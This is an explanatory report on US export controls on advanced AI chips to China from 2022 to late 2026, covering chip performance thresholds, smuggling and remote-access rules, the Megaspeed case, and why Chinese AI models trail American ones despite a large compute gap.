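Since October 2022, US rules have kept Nvidia's best chips out of China's legal market. Chinese companies could usually buy a weaker version, and until November 2026 they could legally rent the best chips in other countries. The early rules restricted chips based on their properties, and Nvidia designed new products to stay within the limits. The newer rules also depend on who will use a chip and where.

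The Commerce Department measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's speed in trillions of calculations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit calculations a second, so its TPP is 15,832. If a chip supports several number formats, the highest result counts. The table shows the TPP of Nvidia's main chips, calculated from their speeds.

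| Chip | TPP | Link to other chips (gigabytes a second) | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) | Legal sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 | Until 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | about 2,000 | 2022 to 2023 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 | No |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 | 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | 2024 to April 2025, then by licence |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 | By licence since January 2026 |
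| B300 | 54,000 | 1,800 | 8,000 | No |

### October 2022: fast chips with fast links

The October 2022 rule restricted advanced chips and their use in supercomputers, and separately restricted chipmaking equipment, according to a later summary by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). A chip needed a licence if it both had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips.

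The A100 was 4% over the limit on total processing performance (TPP) and exactly at the limit on link speed. Nvidia cut the link speed to 400 gigabytes a second without changing the processor, and sold the result in China as the A800. It then made the same change to the H100 to produce the H800. The H800's TPP was more than three times the limit, but Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence because only chips that reached both limits needed one.

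Slower links between chips matter most when thousands of chips train one model together, though engineers can partly compensate by sending less data over those links. DeepSeek used H800s for V3 and R1 (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*).

### October 2023: performance density

A year later BIS dropped the link limit, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough to require a licence. It also began to measure performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this measure, a company could have split a powerful processor into several small chips, each under the TPP limit, and reconnected them. Small chips made with the same technology have a similar density to the original processor, so the new measure covers them.

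Weaker chips were also restricted if they had a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. These limits ended sales of the A800 and H800. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and an area of 814 mm², for a density of 2.9. Its TPP was 1.3% below the 2,400 limit, and its density was 9% below the 3.2 limit.

The 2023 rule left Chinese companies with a legal chip, the H20, that was poor for pretraining. But the rule did not limit memory bandwidth, so the H20 was still good for running models to answer users' questions.

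### December 2024: memory and tools

The December 2024 controls covered high-bandwidth memory and more types of chipmaking equipment. They restricted memory stacks with more than 2 gigabytes a second of bandwidth per square millimetre.

The US controls on high-bandwidth memory didn't apply to memory inside a finished processor, so Nvidia could still sell Chinese companies H20 chips, each with 96 gigabytes of the kind of memory that Huawei could no longer legally buy. The controls limited China's ability to make AI chips far more than its ability to import them.

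### The diffusion rule of January 2025

In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system of export controls. It let companies ship chips freely to 18 close allies, kept the ban on China, and capped the total computing power most other countries could import. Each country's basic allowance was 790 million TPP (total processing performance) from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, and companies could get more by meeting security conditions. The rule also restricted the export of some model weights.

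The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. Nvidia, other companies and some allied governments had objected to it, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morrison Foerster.

Nothing replaced the country limits for 18 months. A company headquartered in China already needed a licence to buy advanced chips anywhere in the world, but a Malaysian or Singaporean company could buy them and rent them to Chinese customers.

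### The H20 ban and its reversal

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to export the H20, or any other chip with similar memory or link bandwidth, to China. This closed the gap left by the 2023 rule. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China and couldn't easily sell it elsewhere, so it took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

The administration reversed its position in July and agreed in August to license H20 sales in return for 15% of the revenue. But China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip, which the company denied, and officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. Over the following months, Chinese policy kept out more chips than the American rules did. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October, compared with about $4.6 billion in the quarter to April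 2025.

### H200 licences in 2026

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25%. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) formally changed the policy from refusing applications by default to reviewing them case by case.

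The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews export applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. It names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The B30A that Nvidia proposed for China would not qualify because, at half the speed of a B300, it would have a TPP of about 27,000. The rule also caps the volume of each product sold to China at half the volume sold to American customers and requires an outside laboratory in the United States to test the chips.

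Allowing exports of the H200 was the biggest relaxation since the controls began, because the chip calculates almost seven times as fast as the H20. China again responded cautiously. Reuters reported in January that Chinese customs officials had told agents the H200 wasn't permitted, and later that the government had approved a first batch for a few large companies. Rhodium Group describes Beijing's policy as an attempt to make China more self-reliant by doing without American chips.

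### Smuggled and rented chips

China also gets American computing power through smuggling and data centres abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute in China.

The Department of Justice (2026) reports charges against 17 people in six investigations since Trump returned to office, over the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips amount to the equivalent of 660,000 H100s. A B300 costs $40,000 and matches about two and a half H100s, so that many chips would be worth more than $10 billion. The criminal cases therefore suggest smuggling on a scale at least compatible with Epoch AI's estimate.

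Chinese users could legally rent American chips in countries such as Malaysia or Norway, where the chips stayed while only the results went to China. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. Based on Pilz and Khan's ratios, roughly a quarter of Chinese users' computing power is outside China.

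If a third of the compute inside China is smuggled, smuggled chips would provide about a quarter of the compute that Chinese companies use, and data centres abroad about another quarter. The rest would come from legal imports and chips made in China. The estimates for smuggling and data centres abroad refer to different dates and are both very uncertain, but they show why the debate in 2026 moved from chip specifications to enforcement.

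### Megaspeed and Jensen Huang's resignation

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company spun off from the Chinese games company 7Road, bought Nvidia chips for data centres in South-East Asia. US officials have investigated whether it diverted chips to China, which would break the export rules. The company denies wrongdoing.

The Justice and Commerce Departments have published part of the chronology of the Megaspeed case. Commerce opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 and in May 2025 asked Nvidia for records of its sales to the company. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

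US export controls have restricted China's access to the most advanced American AI chips since 2022, though the limits have changed several times. The 2022 rules blocked sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 without a licence. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips, but the United States restricted those too in October 2023. Nvidia responded with the less powerful H20. In April 2025 the US government required a licence to sell the H20 to China, and in July Nvidia said the government had assured it that licences would be granted. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue.

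Nvidia's board voted unanimously on 23 November to reinstate Jensen Huang. The board said that senior US officials had given it information and that it was confident his return posed no national security risk. A committee of independent directors is still investigating, and the company has created another committee to oversee export controls. Trump had publicly supported Huang's return.

The New York Times reported, citing unnamed officials, that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Megaspeed investigators in August 2025 and cited permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official who runs BIS. The department says it acted "strictly by the book". No charges or court filings in the Megaspeed case were public by 1 December, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

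None of this establishes that Megaspeed sent chips to China or that Jensen Huang helped it. The government's delay in acting against the company is better documented. It blacklisted Megaspeed 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for the delay, while Trump said Lutnick had been careful not to upset China, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

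### The remote access rule of November 2026

Four days after the resignation, the government released a rule on rented chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It took effect on 19 November. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, as the bureau acknowledged in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

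The rule restricts the renting of computing power by controlling the supply of chips to data centres, without treating every online service as an export. A supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre abroad that provides a large amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data centre operator also needs a licence if it starts serving such customers after receiving the chips.

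A large amount means a combined TPP above 12 million, equal to about 760 H100s or 220 B300s. Morrison Foerster notes that data centres networked to work as one count together. The limit is low for an AI lab. For instance, the 2,304 B200s that ByteDance was renting from Nscale in Norway have about seven times that TPP.

Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, until about 17 February 2027. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users. ByteDance could therefore keep renting chips to run TikTok's recommendations, but would need a licence to rent them for training its Seed models.

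The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. All five had faced limits under the diffusion rule, which the new rule formally abolishes. American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

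Since January 2025, foundries such as TSMC and packaging companies have had to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless the designer is trusted or the manufacturer can show otherwise. The presumption followed the discovery that TSMC had made dies that reached Huawei. The November rule also removes some of the ways to overcome the presumption for designers based in China or owned by a Chinese parent, among others. This will make it harder for a Chinese designer to have an AI chip made abroad by presenting it as something less powerful.

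The rule could still allow some renting. BIS will consider licence applications case by case, so a lenient government could approve most of them. The rule also appears not to cover data centres inside the United States, because the chips installed there are not exported. Chinese companies might therefore move some of their renting there.

### Blacklisting and new legislation

On 23 November, Commerce announced it was adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. They now need a licence for every item covered by US export rules, which officials will refuse by default. Commerce cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out.

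Chris McGuire, who had supported a tougher policy, questioned whether the listing of Megaspeed would work. The listing lacks a footnote, common in similar cases, that extends the ban to foreign-made products containing American technology. The omission could matter a great deal because nearly all Nvidia chips come from Taiwan. BIS replied that its existing rules on AI chips already apply worldwide and that exporting the chips to Megaspeed is now unlawful.

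The Commerce Department had to name each company because a broader rule is not in force. In September 2025 its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the blacklist to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies, then suspended the change for a year as part of a trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. Until then, unlisted subsidiaries are not automatically covered.

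Congress may go further. In early December its leaders agreed to attach three export control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. One would bar sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The bill would put into law a ban that the president can currently lift.

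### The case for controls

The US government's stated reason for the controls is military. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argues that China could use advanced AI to design weapons, conduct cyber-espionage and spread disinformation, and that training and running such systems requires large amounts of computing power.

Supporters of the controls also argue that the next few years matter more than later ones. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and many China hawks expect AI to take over much of the work of building its successors. If that gives the leader a decisive advantage, a temporary lead in computing power could have permanent effects, and it would matter less that China eventually makes its own chips. Some supporters want American labs to slow down for safety, which they think the United States can risk only if China slows down too.

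The strongest evidence that the controls have worked is the compute gap. China's leading developers have about a tenth as much computing power as their American rivals, and Huawei can't make nearly enough chips to replace those that Nvidia is barred from selling to China. Supporters of the controls can also point to AI Futures Project's estimate that the controls make Chinese companies pay about 60% more for compute. Chinese companies would not need to pay so much more if smuggling and renting had made the controls useless.

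### The case against, and the replies

Opponents of the controls first point to lost sales, which could have paid for research. Nvidia's sales to China were about $17 billion in the year to January 2025, or 13% of its revenue. While chips are scarce, the controls reduce Nvidia's revenue by less than these figures suggest, because it can sell most of the chips it doesn't send to China to other customers. The H20 was an exception, since few customers outside China wanted it. The argument about revenue would be much stronger if the shortage ended.

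Jensen Huang and others argue that export controls push China to build its own chip industry, while selling chips to China would keep its developers dependent on Nvidia's hardware and software. In October 2025, Huang said Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced chips had fallen from 95% to zero. Chinese suppliers have gained customers as a result.

Jin and colleagues provide some evidence that developers respond in a similar way. They counted forks, the copies that programmers make of a software project to change it, around major US policy events. Chinese developers made 0.143 more forks per week of each project related to language models, or about one extra copy every seven weeks, compared with 0.012 more per week for American developers. After 2022, Chinese researchers also put relatively more effort into methods that save compute.

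These findings show an association, and other events could explain part of it. For example, DeepSeek released R1 within a week of the diffusion rule, and a famous Chinese model would have attracted Chinese developers regardless of American policy. Copying software is also very different from making chips, so the study doesn't measure the kind of self-reliance that worries Nvidia.

Jin and colleagues note that self-reliance was already a national priority in China's five-year plan that began in 2016, before the controls. Beijing also discouraged purchases of the H20 and H200 when the United States allowed them. It is therefore doubtful that more sales would keep China dependent on American chips for long. The controls have probably sped up China's push for self-reliance by giving its chipmakers guaranteed customers, but in the short term Huawei's output depends much more on memory supply and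 manufacturing yields than on demand. Controls on chipmaking tools and memory are therefore important to the supporters' case, because blocking only finished chips would give China a reason to make its own without making that harder.

The events of 2026 best support the objection that the controls are weakly enforced. When hundreds of thousands of chips are smuggled despite the rules, honest sellers bear the costs and dishonest ones profit. Opponents see this as a reason to give up on strict limits, while supporters want to pay for more inspectors and punish companies sooner. The Megaspeed delay is consistent with both views, since the government had the power to act in 2025 and did not use it. The Commerce Department says its penalties have reached record levels, but large fines don't show what share of smuggling it catches.

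Supporters and opponents of the controls also measure success differently. Supporters count chips, and they see a gap of ten to one as a sign that the policy works. Opponents look at models, where the gap is a matter of months, and at the sales of Chinese chipmakers. The remote access rule could test whether chips or models are the better guide. If the government enforces it strictly, Chinese labs could lose much of their rented overseas compute in 2027, and the quality of their next models would show how much they had needed it.

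## Why do Chinese models stay close with so much less computing power?

The frontier moves so fast that, at recent growth rates, a tenfold advantage in compute should produce a lead of between five and 12 months. The five largest American developers have about ten times as much compute as the five largest Chinese ones, and Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025. Chinese labs also save compute by learning from the leaders' results, by serving fewer users themselves and, according to the US government, by training on the outputs of American models.

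### Converting compute into months

Researchers combine compute and algorithmic efficiency into one quantity, called effective compute. If a lab has four times as much compute as a year ago, and its methods now need a third as much compute for the same result, it has 12 times as much effective compute.

Suppose effective compute at the frontier grows by a factor r each year, and a follower with equally good methods has G times less compute than the leader. The leader passed the follower's present level when its own effective compute was G times smaller than it is now. The follower's lag is therefore:

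lag in months = 12 × ln(G) ÷ ln(r)

With an r of 12, a tenfold compute gap corresponds to a lag of about 11 months. A seven-month lag would correspond to only about a fourfold gap, so Chinese labs would be performing as if they had more than twice their actual compute. This result depends heavily on r.

| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly growth in efficiency | r | Lag from a tenfold gap | Gap that matches a seven-month lag |
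|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | None | 3 | 25 months | 1.9 times |
| 5 times | 2 times | 10 | 12 months | 3.8 times |
| 4 times | 3 times | 12 | 11 months | 4.3 times |
| 5 times | 10 times | 50 | 7 months | 9.8 times |
| 5 times | 50 times | 250 | 5 months | 25 times |

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Growth in efficiency is much less certain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of about threefold to fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) argues that such figures miss most of the gains from post-training. Its best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold.

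If the best guess for r is right, a tenfold gap in computing power should produce a lag of seven months, so it is hardly surprising that Chinese models stay close. It would be very surprising if r were only 3.

The formula assumes that both sides have equally good methods, so unpublished American methods would make the real lag longer. It also assumes that compute is equally valuable at every scale, which may be wrong. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. If other improvements work this way, a lab with ten times the compute has more than a tenfold advantage.

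Growth in training compute may also slow. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by only 2.5 times a year, half as fast as the compute used in frontier training runs. Leading labs can outpace the chip supply for a while by taking a larger share of it. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and each dollar buys about 49% more computing power every year. But if growth in training compute slowed to 2.5 times a year and efficiency grew threefold, a tenfold compute gap would put China 14 months behind, a longer lag than the same gap produces now.

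The formula works worst just after a breakthrough. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek used 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train R1, and guesses that OpenAI used ten times as many for o1. R1 came out 130 days after OpenAI's first preview of o1. For a tenfold gap in computing to produce a lag of only 130 days, r would have to be about 650, far above any serious estimate. DeepSeek instead benefited from OpenAI having already shown that the method worked.

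### What followers can skip

A follower doesn't have to test every idea the leader tested, because researchers change jobs and talk to each other, and the leader's published results show which directions are worth the effort. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, despite limited public information.

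Any such saving is easier to see at MiniMax than at Zhipu. OpenAI spent about 35 times as much as MiniMax on research compute but, by Denain and Wu's estimated shares, only about 15 times as much on final runs. For Zhipu, the ratio falls only from 23 to 18. Both Chinese companies still use most of their research compute for experiments, so copying has not removed the need to run their own.

Chinese labs also learn from each other. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, by aiproem, cites interviewees who said that DeepSeek's open releases give other labs a strong base model, which they then improve through post-training. One lab's pretraining experiments can save compute at several others. This advantage depends heavily on DeepSeek continuing to publish.

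MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tries to measure the full benefit of following. It estimates that once a model has reached a given score, the least compute needed to match that score falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. With compute also growing fivefold a year, a follower at a tenfold disadvantage would need only five or six months to match the leader's earlier model. That is very close to the lags analysts measured in 2026.

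The estimate of 60 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* may be too high because it relies on benchmark scores, which can rise faster than general ability. A reader of the paper's LessWrong version also thought 60 was too high, but thought the usual figure of three was too low for catching up, partly because that figure leaves out distillation and post-training.

Epoch AI doubts that imitation alone could make up for a tenfold gap in computing power. Even a lab that understood a new model's methods on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for its own training run, while the leader kept improving its models. Leading labs can also copy Chinese ones, especially when the Chinese labs publish their designs.

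### Taking apart DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek's efficient methods lowered the cost of its models, but the best-known cost figure covers only one training run. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 counts 2.788 million hours on H800 chips and multiplies them by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. Pretraining took 2.664 million of those hours, teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000.

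The number of chip-hours is plausible. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six calculations per parameter per token, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ in total. To finish in 2.664 million chip-hours, each chip had to do about 340 trillion useful calculations a second, which is 17% of an H800's peak 8-bit speed. Large training runs often reach at least that percentage of peak speed.

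The report says the figure leaves out earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out salaries, the cost of collecting data, and the later training that turned V3 into R1. If final runs made up 10% to 23% of DeepSeek's research compute, as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, all the research compute behind V3 would have cost about $25 million to $58 million. DeepSeek's total spending was much higher. At $2 an hour per chip, renting the 20,000 H100s and H800s that SemiAnalysis thinks DeepSeek could use would cost $350 million a year.

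Some of the saving also came from the normal fall in costs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, and that DeepSeek was following the same trend as everyone else. At that rate, a run that cost $5.6 million at the end of 2024 would have cost about $11 million six months earlier and $22 million a year earlier. In Amodei's view, the new development was that the latest reduction came from a Chinese company.

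Amodei runs a competitor, but a Chinese engineer who wrote a widely shared rebuttal agreed with him on this point. According to Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, the engineer credited DeepSeek with excellent engineering rather than a revolutionary new design, and argued that any capable, well-funded team could have reached the same level by then.

Other analysts give Chinese efficiency more weight. Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum Group said in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) that Chinese labs had made attention calculations about ten times simpler because they had too few chips for the more demanding method. Attention is only part of a model's work, though, so the total saving is smaller. Chinese labs also publish these methods, so American labs can use them too, and a method that helps both sides equally leaves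 a tenfold gap unchanged.

### Serving users and running experiments

The gap in compute used to develop new models is smaller than the gap in total compute, because American labs use much of theirs to answer users' questions. In 2025, Anthropic spent about 60% of its compute budget on research and 40% on serving users. Zhipu spent about 95% on research in the first half of that year. If these shares were typical of the two countries' labs, a tenfold gap in total compute would mean a roughly sixfold gap in research compute.

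Open weights help Chinese labs keep that share high, because customers can run the models on other companies' chips. Bresnick and colleagues (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, counted at least 16 providers based outside China, including Amazon, that offer DeepSeek's latest model. DeepSeek gets users abroad without using its own chips, and American companies supply much of the hardware.

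But Zhipu's figures are old, and demand for Chinese models has grown since. Moonshot had to stop taking subscriptions after it launched Kimi K3, so serving users now competes with research for computing power at Chinese labs too.

RAND uses a factory to explain why a country with far fewer chips can still build a competitive model. A company with one production line can make the same flagship product as a company with ten. But it can't make as many copies, try as many new products or spread its costs as widely. Export controls therefore do more damage to a country's whole AI industry than to any single training run. Even OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

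In spring 2025, RAND also predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but they didn't on the broad indices. RAND explained well how China could stay close, but underestimated how much the extra compute would help the leaders.

### The American accusations of 2026

US companies and officials say that Chinese labs stay close by distilling American models on a very large scale. The companies' terms of use forbid this.

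In February, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was systematically collecting its models' outputs. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had obtained more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security, an American legal and policy site. Anthropic later accused Alibaba of the largest such campaign.

The White House made the same general charge in a memo in April, shortly before President Trump was due to visit Beijing (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In July, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of targeting Claude Fable 5 (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot at the end of September (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*,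 2026).

The most detailed document is a joint advisory on Chinese distillation that three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), issued in September. It names six companies.

| Company | Alleged period | American models allegedly distilled |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Since late 2024 | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok |
| Moonshot | Since mid-2025 | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT |
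| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude, Gemini |
| StepFun, a Shanghai start-up | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT |
| Zhipu | By mid-2026 | Claude, GPT |

The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and say the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it excludes the true cost of distilled data.

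The dates don't fit that last claim well. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The advisory lists a dozen American models that DeepSeek supposedly used for them, but at least half came out later, including GPT-5 in August 2025. The later models could have helped with the updated versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek released during 2025, but not with the run that cost $5.6 million. Older models on the list, such as GPT-4o, could have helped with that run.

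### How China and the companies replied

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis. It said that distillation is common everywhere, that American companies distil Chinese models too, and that China would retaliate if the United States punished Chinese companies (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026)). A foreign ministry spokesperson who had not yet read the advisory credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation (Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026)).

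The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported that none of the six companies answered requests for comment. DeepSeek had said earlier that it trained V3 on ordinary web pages and had not intentionally used data generated by OpenAI's models, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*. V3 could still have learned from such data unintentionally, because the web now contains a lot of text generated by ChatGPT.

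The ministry is right that American companies learn from Chinese models. The American lab Thinking Machines used text generated by Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its model Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*. But Moonshot publishes that model for others to use, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms prohibit rivals from training on their models' outputs. Breaking those terms may not legally be theft. Several experts quoted in Shen (2026), *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, noted that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

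Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, mocked the accusation about Fable 5 by pointing out that K3 came out about two weeks after Fable 5. According to scaling01's dates, Fable 5 appeared in June, which would make the interval closer to five weeks. Either way, Moonshot must have done most of K3's training before it could use Fable 5, though it could still have used some of Fable 5's outputs in the last stages.

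### How much does distillation help?

Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap by "several times" but doesn't close it. The evidence comes mostly from companies that distil their own or openly published models. DeepSeek, for instance, trained smaller models on answers from its R1 model. One with seven billion parameters scored 93% on a mathematics benchmark, close to R1's 97%, but only 49% on graduate-level science questions, where R1 scored 72%. A small model can pick up a narrow skill this way much more easily than broad knowledge.

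If distillation cuts the computing power needed by a factor of three, then by the formula it shortens the lag by about five months when r is 12 and a little over three months when r is 50. That would equal a large part of the present lag, but ending distillation would not by itself put Chinese labs years behind.

Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, thinks the benefit of distillation is shrinking. In *How distillation is used today* (2026), he explains that a stronger model's answers are most useful at the start of post-training, when a lab enters a field where it has little data of its own. Most of the work comes afterwards, and reinforcement learning now accounts for more of the final performance. He adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and doubts that Fable 5 had any effect on K3 as a teacher. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) likewise calls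 distillation helpful but far from the main source of Chinese progress.

The pattern of accusations gives these sceptics some support. If distillation were the core of Chinese AI development, one would expect the heaviest users to lead. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February, yet Moonshot and DeepSeek have built stronger models. ByteDance is not among the six companies in the advisory, though its best model was close behind the American leader in Arena's ratings in March. This evidence is limited, because ByteDance may have distilled without being caught, and the number of exchanges is a poor guide to their quality.

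The agencies infer distillation's importance from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but these are better evidence that the companies wanted the data than that the data improved their models. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that cutting Chinese labs off from this data would set them back temporarily. Independent labs such as Moonshot would suffer most, because companies like ByteDance have plenty of data from their own products.

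### Benchmarks, real work and too many explanations

Chinese models may be further behind than public benchmarks suggest, since they do worse on private benchmarks and long tasks. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish, but those results may overstate its general ability. Gradient Flow, a newsletter on data and AI, adds that American labs learn from many users who do serious work and run into failures that benchmarks miss.

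There is less evidence from companies. Ameya Kanitkar of Larridin, which measures how businesses use AI, told Osmonbekov that Chinese models handle about 75% of engineering tasks "reasonably well", at a fifth of the cost of American ones. The American models are still better at the hardest tasks. Both findings are consistent with Chinese models being some months behind, because most everyday work doesn't need the best model available.

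If the true lag is eight months, as the US government's testers found for DeepSeek V4, it corresponds to a compute gap of about fivefold when r is 12 and nearly 14-fold when r is 50. The results of the harder tests therefore explain part of the puzzle if r is 12 and all of it if r is 50.

Together, these explanations would put Chinese models closer to American ones than they usually are. Serving fewer users would cut a tenfold gap in computing power to about sixfold. Putting a larger share of research compute into final runs would cut it to about fivefold at Zhipu's rate and to less than threefold at MiniMax's. If distillation then saved another factor of three, Chinese models should be level with American ones or about two months behind. The actual lag is usually longer, so either some of these savings are smaller than they look or American labs have better unpublished methods that cancel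 part of them, and probably both are true.

### Is compute the decisive input?

In its May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic argues that compute matters more than anything else. It accepts that Chinese labs have world-class researchers, but says the labs have stayed close only by smuggling and renting American chips and by distilling American models. It also argues that better algorithms can't replace compute for long, because labs need compute to run the experiments that produce them, so a lead in compute becomes a lead in algorithms.

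Anthropic thinks closing both routes could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. By the formula, the lower figure is plausible and the higher one doubtful. If r is 12, a 12-month lead requires a 12-fold gap in effective compute, and a 24-month lead requires a 144-fold gap. If r is 50, the required gaps are 50-fold and 2,500-fold. The widest ratio in Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030 is 17, which would give a lead of nine to 14 months. For that ratio to give a two-year lead, growth at the frontier would have to slow to about fourfold a year, but Anthropic expects it to accelerate.

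Jeffrey Ding responded to Anthropic's paper in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a 2026 issue of the newsletter ChinAI. Ding argues that the paper treats uncertain assumptions as settled, like religious dogma. Amodei had predicted in January 2025 that AI would surpass nearly all humans at nearly everything in 2026 or 2027, but the paper says 2028. Ding also rejects the idea that armies could put new AI abilities to use within weeks, since electricity took decades to change how armies worked. If the benefits of AI take ten years or more to arrive, a lead of several months is worth little, and the risk that controls speed up China's own chip industry matters more.

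Ding's critique is stronger on the value of a lead than on its causes. On distillation, Ding mainly questions whether Anthropic is the right company to complain, since it paid $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had pirated books. This objection has no bearing on how much distillation helps. Ding also doesn't dispute that Chinese labs are short of compute.

Chinese developers themselves say that limited access to computing power holds them back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Zhipu's Tang Jie said in early 2026 that the gap with the United States might be widening, a remark that Epoch AI links to computing power. Anthropic's paper quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips to China "huge, really huge".

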